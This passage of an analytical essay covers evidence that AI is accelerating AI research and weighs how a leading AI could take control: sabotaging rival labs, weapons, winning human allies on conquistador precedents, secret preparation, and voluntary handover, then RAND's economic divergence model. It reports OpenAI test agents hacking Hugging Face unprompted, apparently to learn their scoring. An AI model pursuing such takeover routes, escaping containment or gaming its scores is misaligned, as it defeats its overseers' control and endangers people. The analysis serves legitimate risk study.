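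Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few months earlier, in August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a confidential version of that report, however, it put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Markus Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

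### What a doubling means for researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

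Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling progress with the same chips would take nine times as much research labour. Cotra puts the figure at 4 to 9 times for the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 times today, because researchers have by now used up the easier ideas.

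Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times, which fits Cotra's calculation surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In February, METR (2026) concluded that its own experiment had probably underestimated how much AI speeds up programmers, because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Cotra's calculation avoids both problems, but it holds only if the doubling is real and AI caused it.

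The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the figure one gets by attributing 80% of METR's measured increase to AI. Because the estimate is based on the same evidence as METR's, it can't independently confirm it.

### Google DeepMind and the choice of experiments

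Google DeepMind appeared to find the opposite in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI was writing most of its production code. The finding comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Decrypt covered that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

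Seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports from the interview that AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

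These statements conflict less than they seem to. METR (2026) had warned in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve the term for much stronger feedback. Kavukcuoglu's description fits the weaker meaning. AI could also do much of the work while progress stayed steady, if new ideas were getting harder to find. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress. For example, Artificial Analysis measured only a small gain in intelligence from the fourth of the models, Gemini 4 Neon.

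Google's result doesn't contradict METR's either, because the two results concern different companies. Anthropic may have better internal tools than Google or use them more. The two companies also used different indexes, and METR needed recent unreleased models to see the acceleration clearly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant, which separated the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

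Waiting for experiments is one of the main limits on how much AI can speed up research. In Cotra's model, getting 2.3 times as much out of every experiment would make methods improve about 1.5 times as fast with no extra labour. But eight short tasks are a narrow sample of a laboratory's work, and its own researchers may choose experiments better than the recruits did.

### What narrows and widens the gaps

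Trailing labs catch up partly by hiring the leader's researchers. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) describes top researchers moving quickly between rival labs, drawn by salaries like those of professional athletes. Researchers who change jobs can't legally take code with them, but they remember which ideas failed, which can save a rival months of experiments.

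Publication spreads ideas more widely. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag of open models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and another of its models, which made the smaller models far better at reasoning. A competitor can do something similar with enough of the leading model's answers. It has to be able to query the model, so a model that stays internal is much harder to copy without stealing it. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, of a very advanced model trained in the near future.

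Computing power should widen the gaps, because the richest companies can train larger models and run more experiments. Lambert found it surprising that this advantage had not produced a growing lead over open models, especially from the second half of 2025 on. This is some of the best evidence that strong forces narrow the gaps, but the pattern may not last. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) identifies training directly on users' feedback as the first clear technical area that closed laboratories could dominate, because a company with many customers gets a steady supply of feedback that someone who only downloads a model lacks.

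Secrecy is increasing too. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information really would help them, Anthropic knows things about AI research that its competitors would have to discover for themselves. Only Anthropic's staff can use its strongest internal models, which adds to its advantage. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their systems with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is offhand, but with that much more computing power, a company could get much more out of a model than its customers do, even after release.

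So far these advantages have not given Anthropic a lasting lead over OpenAI. By METR's estimate, Anthropic had been improving at about twice its old rate for a year, but OpenAI still caught up in November. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI has sped up too.

### From a few months to an overwhelming lead

If AI progresses at twice its earlier rate, a three-month lead amounts to 7 points on Epoch's index. That is slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and nobody would expect the owner of GPT-5.5 to overpower a world equipped with GPT-5. Fable 5.2 scores about 37 points higher than o1-mini, which was released in September 2024. For a three-month lead to be that large, the top score would have to rise by about 150 points a year, more than ten times the earlier rate.

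Some forecasters expect progress to speed up much more. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, by the end of 2027 there will probably be an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. Their methods give median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now think has happened. They were right to revise a model that missed so badly, but they don't yet know why it failed, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates.

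One year of faster progress could be the start of a runaway process or a single step up to a new steady rate, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell which. Benjamin Todd faced a similar problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026, when Mythos seemed to show six months of progress in two months but was only one model. METR has since added more data points and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. It would take more months of data to show whether the rate keeps rising.

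Benchmarks may also become less informative when they matter most. Most of the tests in the index were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A model that gets nearly everything right could be slightly or far better than the tests require. A model's score also reflects the research that went into building it, so if a company built a model that tripled the speed of its research, the effect would first appear in the scores of that model's successors. People outside the company would see it only once the company released those successors or gave outsiders access.

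## Turning a lead into control: sabotage, force, persuasion and handover

Even the most capable AI would begin as software on its owner's computers. The owner could switch it off, and other people would still run the armies, factories and police. To take control, the AI would have to change this while it was still ahead. The leading companies are only months apart, so a plan that took three years would give competitors time to catch up.

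### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six tasks that matter most for gaining power: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. An AI that excels at one of them has what Bostrom calls a "cognitive superpower".

Drexler points out that Bostrom's definition of a superpower is demanding. An AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for ability that is enormous by present standards but need not exceed everyone else's. An AI that found software flaws a thousand times faster than the best human team would have a supercapability in hacking. But if banks, governments and rival companies had already used similar systems to repair those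 flaws, it would not have a superpower, because there would be few flaws left to exploit.

This correction doesn't refute Bostrom, whose own book contains the definition. Drexler also accepts that AI research done by AI could open a wide gap between first and second place, which might give the leader a decisive advantage. He argues that whether a superintelligent AI could take over also depends on what everyone else has, which people can influence.

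For some tasks, the rest of the world's combined ability is hard to estimate. Twenty rivals that each did an eighth as much routine research as the leader would together do two and a half times as much as the leader. But a hundred weak chess players voting on every move would still lose to a grandmaster. If planning a takeover is more like chess, an AI might have a superpower in strategy long before it had one in production.

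### What a route to control requires

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale sets out six questions for judging any proposed route to world domination: whether it is likely to work, whether the technology exists or would take a fundamental breakthrough, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long someone would need to control the AI, and how others could counter it. A route that needs a few hours of control might be open to a rogue employee, while one that needs a few days might suit a military coup.

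Pimpale calls an advantage decisive only if its holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while still developing its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had few or no atomic weapons. President Eisenhower rejected that kind of war because of the death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." An AI might not share his reluctance, so it could have options that no democratic government would take.

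An AI acting against its owner's wishes would also depend on secrecy. A state can announce that it has nuclear weapons and get its way by threatening to use them, but the AI would be more like a company with a hidden swarm of armed drones, which loses its advantage as soon as the government finds out. The longer the AI's preparations took, the more chances people would have to discover them.

Pimpale expects the first workable route to control to use technology that people already foresee, as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. This makes it possible to assess the main routes in advance, though Pimpale's list ends with "unknown unknowns".

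### Sabotage, weapons and politics

Sabotaging the other AI projects would probably be the fastest route to control. It needs little more than computers and network access, which a leading AI would already have, and it might take only days or weeks. It could also widen the lead. If capability doubles every month, delaying the nearest follower by three months would turn an eightfold lead into a 64-fold one.

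A leader using sabotage would have to disrupt every serious rival at about the same time, because the first attack would warn the rest. The victims could restore their work from offline copies, and their own AI systems, only slightly weaker than the attacker, could help them look for intruders. Sabotage would therefore delay rivals, which helps only if the leader has another way to take control before they recover.

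In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test calculated their scores. This was a serious failure of containment, but it fell far short of disabling a competitor, and people discovered it.

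Weak security can also help the followers, because a state that was falling behind could steal the leader's model instead of waiting to build its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and think quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to level 4 or 5 within months.

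New weapons take longer, because someone has to build and test them. Suppose AI cut the time to design a weapon to one month, but building the factory and producing enough weapons still took a year. A follower three months behind could finish its own weapons three months after the leader, so the leader would keep its lead but would have to win within those three months. Everybody else would also have a year to notice the factory. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may fail when an army first uses it, and that a country under attack might still launch a few nuclear missiles. A decisive weapon would have to prevent that retaliation or make it harmless.

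Improving the software in existing weapons would avoid the wait for factories to build new ones. Better software could fly drones, aim missile defences and analyse intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might also make it much easier to find nuclear submarines and warheads, which would make a disarming first strike more tempting. But only someone who already commands an army can use these improvements. An AI in a company's data centre would first have to persuade a government to trust it with weapons, or take them over. Killing most of humanity would not help the AI as long as it depended on people to run power stations and make chips.

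Gaining political influence takes few materials but a lot of time. Even an AI that was unusually good at campaigning would have to wait for elections, which are often years apart. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that a lead of months would be long enough for this, or for getting rich enough to outbid every competitor for staff and chips. Winning over a few people who already hold power would be quicker.

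### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes taken over large societies by winning allies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that an AI could take over the world while starting with only a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. He then had to leave to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. The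 Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them as well.

Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor and ruled through puppets, though the Spanish did not put down the last resistance until 1572. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

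Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the invaders' success. They also had more experience of conquest and diplomacy than the people they met. They knew which factions to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise. An AI with a similar advantage would not need miraculous weapons to take control.

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war. Barnett cited an estimate that it killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Smallpox also wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. In most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

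Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Epidemics played no part in Afonso's success. Even if disease had killed nine tenths of an empire of ten million, 168 soldiers would still have faced a million people. But this arithmetic probably understates the damage, because a state that loses nine tenths of its people may lose nearly all of its ability to raise and command an army.

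Local allies matter even more for the comparison with AI. In the last battle for Tenochtitlán, the Spanish made up about 1% of their own side. When a reader raised this point in the discussion KatjaGrace hosted, Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have human allies too. It might advise one side in a world war and somehow end up in charge. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he rejected the simple model of military takeover that many people seemed to have in mind, one version of which is that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. If he is right, an AI could take control without a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

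Kokotajlo's cases are good evidence that a small force can win, but much weaker evidence that a short lead is enough. The conquest of Mexico took about two years, and the Aztecs had no prospect of making steel and gunpowder in that time, but a rival AI company could match the leader within months. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had time to modernise its army and economy, and it kept its independence. Afonso succeeded without a large technological advantage, but he took ports, not whole empires. The conquistadors also had a home country their opponents could not reach, whereas an AI would run in data centres that police can find.

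### Why a capable AI might not attack

Barnett also gives a more general reason to doubt that AI will take over violently. Forms of power such as wealth, military strength and business revenue are very unequally distributed, but it is rare for anyone to have more than 80% of the total. He thinks there will probably be many AI systems with different training and aims, and he sees no clear reason for even copies of one system to act as a single agent. If AI systems gradually get better at working together, people should have time to notice and respond.

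Barnett then argues that even an AI that could win might prefer to trade. Let $W$ be the value to the AI of ruling the world, $F$ the value of trying and failing, and $T$ the value of getting rich within the law. If $p$ is its chance of success, it does better by attacking only if

$$pW+(1-p)F>T$$

Suppose ruling is worth 100 to an AI and a failed attack is worth 0. If lawful trade is worth 90, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if trade is worth 30, a chance above 30% is enough. Barnett thinks trade will usually be worth nearly as much as conquest, because war destroys resources and people too weak to resist are not much of a threat. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, which is low for the debate about AI risk but still alarming.

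But $T$ might be very low for current AI systems, because they can't legally own property and their developers replace them after a few months. A misaligned AI that expected a successor with different goals would gain little from obeying the law, and its chance of a successful revolt would shrink as its rivals caught up. Barnett suggests giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. That might help, but it would also let them accumulate wealth and influence. Critics add that people have often overturned laws once they were strong enough, and that an attacker can choose the field with the weakest defences.

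### Why weaker rivals might win together

Millidge expects weaker AI systems to unite against a leader. He compares this to strategy games like Civilization, in which larger empires grow faster. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually extends the lead, but human opponents soon form an alliance because they can see that the leader will otherwise win. An AI that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several together, and Millidge thinks this could keep a small group of powerful AI systems in balance indefinitely.

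The number of rivals needed to outweigh a leader depends on the size of its lead. If strength adds up, nine followers could outweigh a leader 8 times as strong as each of them, but it would take 65 if the leader were 64 times as strong. Only a handful of companies are close to the frontier, so a coalition of AI developers might be enough in the first case but not in the second. Governments could also join, and a government can cut off a data centre's electricity however capable the AI running there is. Millidge allows that extremely fast growth could let a leader win before its opponents organised.

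The Spanish conquest of Mexico complicates the argument that coalitions will stop a dominant power. Weaker states there did unite against the strongest power, the Aztec empire, but Cortés led their alliance. A coalition protects the world only if its members can tell which power is most dangerous. An AI that seemed helpful and was not obviously in the lead might find many willing allies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate a world whose best other systems were at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over a competitor at level 29. If the leader climbed one level a month, a three-month lead would put it only three levels ahead. It would have to climb five levels a month for the same three-month lead to put it 15 levels ahead. They also suggest that catching up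 may be easier than moving further ahead, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models.

An intelligence explosion might produce such a jump. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make AI harder to control, so the country that won the race might not be able to use its advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it won't reassure anyone who fears domination by the AI itself, because they fear an AI that is far ahead and out of its makers' control. Their case against a decisive lead is therefore strongest if progress stays fairly steady.

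### Handing over control by consent

People might also hand control to AI. This wouldn't require a fast attack, or even a long lead, because nobody would be trying to stop it.

The possibility of handover became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in February that, where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

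Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

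*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders point towards a handover. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support one, but this is one person's impression.

Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover without wanting it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this a "silent consensus" that exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who said rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other option after superintelligence. Mowshowitz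 (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies have no better plan, though they know that people don't want a handover. He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence.

Drexler argued in 2019 that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over their most important decisions. He accepts that they will let AI make tactical decisions, such as when to fire a defensive missile or sell a share, because a slower opponent loses. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose between them. In an emergency, a leader could pick quickly from the list, or could have approved a flexible plan in advance. American nuclear strategy provides for a very swift counterstrike, for example, but officials have revised it over decades. Giving up the final choice would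 therefore become riskier and less beneficial.

The November dispute gives this argument some support. Amodei, Altman and Wang work for competing companies, yet all three rejected a handover of society to AI, and none presented rule by AI as an advantage over the others. But Mills reports that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, recently repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Public statements are also easy to make, and the companies delegate a great deal to AI in practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

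Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, a company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to review them all. A competitor that checked one decision in twenty would need only about one. Nobody at that competitor would have decided to give up control, but its managers would know much less about what it was doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

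Whoever writes the list of options also has much of the power. A president who always picks the AI's first suggestion still has the authority to decide but isn't really using it. Drexler proposes that AI advisers set out the costs, benefits and risks of several options without trying to win approval for any of them. But he admits that competition may favour systems that tell people what they want to hear.

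Drexler's claim also has two exceptions. He expects leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them, and competition could lead to such removals. For example, shareholders might dismiss a chief executive who kept overruling the AI and losing money. He also assumes that people are not highly confident in the AI's choices. If they came to trust it completely, as some supporters of a handover expect, the risk that makes leaders hold on to their authority would seem to disappear. A misaligned AI that behaved well for years could earn the same trust.

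A handover would create a single ruler only if the same AI made most of the important decisions and people could no longer take that power back. A hospital that lets one company's AI choose treatments can switch to another supplier as long as its doctors can still judge the results. If every hospital, bank and ministry used the same system and had dismissed the people who knew how to work without it, they might all keep the legal right to switch it off but be unable to exercise that right.

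## Whether a leader could win by economic growth alone

A leader whose economy could outgrow everyone else's would not have to sabotage its rivals or persuade anyone to hand over power. That takes enormous growth. In a 2014 discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, Christiano imagined a billion-dollar team. If its productivity rose 10,000-fold, the team would produce only $10 trillion a year, while world output averaged $74 trillion a year between 2008 and 2017. The team would have needed a 74,000-fold increase to match everyone else combined.

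AI companies now start from a much higher base than Christiano's team. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, it makes $68 billion a year. The International Monetary Fund projects world output of about $126 trillion for 2026, so Anthropic would have to grow about 1,900-fold to match it. That would take 11 doublings, compared with the 16 that Christiano's team needed.

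Revenue overstates an AI company's share of world output, because the company passes much of it on to suppliers of chips and electricity, while world output counts only what each producer adds. The revenue also comes from customers in the rest of the economy, who can't keep paying more than they earn. To produce more than the rest of the world, an AI company would eventually have to own the machines that make steel, food and power stations.

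Christiano doubted that a small group would usually try to gain power by keeping a technology to itself. A technology is worth more when more people use it, so its inventors normally sell or lease it, and the advantage spreads. Grace gave the example of writing, whose inventor, if there was only one, probably should not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power. She added that AI could produce more than all of humanity without dominating anything, because its many copies might work for different owners.

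### RAND's model of two blocs

A country or an alliance starts from a much larger base than a company. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) examines when such a bloc's early lead in AI would fade and when it would keep growing. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot catch up.

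The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc. Income per person in each depends on its capital, the quality of its technology and how much AI labour it uses. Sytsma measures every gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means equality, 0.69 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundred times. The income gap is

$$\Delta y=\alpha\,\Delta\kappa+(1-\alpha)(\Delta x+\Delta z)$$

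Here $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per person, $\Delta x$ is the gap in technology quality, and $\Delta z$ is the gap in deployment (how far AI adds to the human workforce). Capital's share of income is $\alpha$, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. A leader with twice the follower's level in all three would be about 3.2 times as rich per person. If investors respond quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, the capital gap grows to $\Delta x+\Delta z$, and the leader in this example becomes four times as rich. If they respond slowly, the capital gap follows the income gap at only 7% to 12% a year.

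Three equations describe how the gaps change. A dot means the rate of change per year, and $\Delta h$ is the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres.

$$\Delta\dot{x}=\phi+\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\,\Delta\bar{z}$$

$$\Delta\dot{z}=\xi+\rho\,\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z-\tau(\Delta z-\Delta h)^{+}$$

$$\Delta\dot{h}=\psi+\mu\,\Delta y+\lambda_h\Delta h$$

The leader learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the smaller of $\Delta z$ and $\Delta h$. The plus sign after the bracket means the term is zero unless deployment has outpaced hardware. The other symbols are defined below, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are unrelated to the same letters in the earlier equation for research.

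| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi,\xi,\psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
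| $\beta$ | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How strongly higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

As a guide to the scale, a $\lambda_x$ of −0.14 would halve a technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

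### When a gap widens by itself

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\tau$ then drop out, and technology and deployment affect only each other:

$$\Delta\dot{x}=\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\Delta z,\qquad \Delta\dot{z}=\rho\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z$$

To find out whether the gaps grow, suppose both change in proportion to $e^{rt}$, so that a positive $r$ means growth and a negative $r$ means decline. Substituting this into the two equations gives

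$$r^2-(\lambda_x+\lambda_z)\,r+(\lambda_x\lambda_z-\beta\rho)=0$$

The two solutions for $r$ add up to $\lambda_x+\lambda_z$ and multiply to $\lambda_x\lambda_z-\beta\rho$. Both are negative only if their sum is negative and their product is positive, so the gaps shrink only if

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$$

The forces that close the gaps have to be stronger than the feedback loop in which better AI is used more widely and wider use improves it further.

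Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario has $\lambda_x=\lambda_z=-0.25$, $\beta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$. The lead fades because $\lambda_x+\lambda_z=-0.5$ is negative and $\lambda_x\lambda_z=0.0625$ is far more than $\beta\rho=0.005$. The slower of the two decay rates is about 0.18 per year, which halves the remaining gap roughly every four years.

In the "development flywheel" scenario, gaps also close fairly quickly by themselves, with $\lambda_x=\lambda_z=-0.2$, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9. Although $\lambda_x+\lambda_z$ is still negative, the lead grows, with $r=0.7$, because $\lambda_x\lambda_z=0.04$ is far less than $\beta\rho=0.81$. This does not require recursive improvement in the narrow sense, because the technology gap would close if deployment did not keep reopening it.

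The growth is extreme because $r$ is the growth rate of the logarithm of the leader's advantage. At $r=0.7$ the logarithm doubles every year, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite.

Hardware would also run short long before then. If capital adjusts quickly when that happens, the second condition becomes $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)>\beta\mu$. In the flywheel scenario, $\lambda_h$ is −0.2 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09. The lead still grows, but $r$ falls to 0.15 and the logarithm takes about four and a half years to double. A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader without stopping its lead from growing, because the richer bloc can afford to build more chip factories.

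### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each run covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Sytsma counted the gap as severe if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that gap from equal incomes in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

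| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead widens, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
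| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made severe gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the lead faded. That share hardly changed because the stability test does not depend on the head start. In the middle group, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, so those runs are less alarming than they look.

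The 100-fold threshold was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96%, $\lambda_x$ was positive, meaning that better AI directly widened the technology gap. These 1,942 runs took about ten years on average to reach the threshold. Of the other 82, 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel alone.

Sytsma then repeated the severe runs, letting the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules.

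| Intervention | Strength | Severe gaps avoided when $\lambda_x$ is positive | Severe gaps avoided in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

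When strong denial did not prevent a severe gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if $\lambda_x$ was positive and 6.9 years otherwise. Starting earlier helped most in the self-reinforcing runs. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of severe gaps if it began early, but this share fell quickly as the follower waited.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. The self-reinforcing runs support this, but the other runs support it only partly. In those other runs, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold mark it avoided three times as many severe gaps as weak denial. The percentages in the last column are based on only about 80 runs.

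Denial's poor results against self-reinforcing technology follow almost directly from the chosen parameters. Medium denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04, and only 8% of the positive range lies below 0.04, so the self-reinforcement usually survives. Denial would also be difficult in practice because the follower would have to keep chips from a much richer rival, whereas the country now restricting chip exports is the United States, the leader in AI.

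### How far the results depend on the ranges

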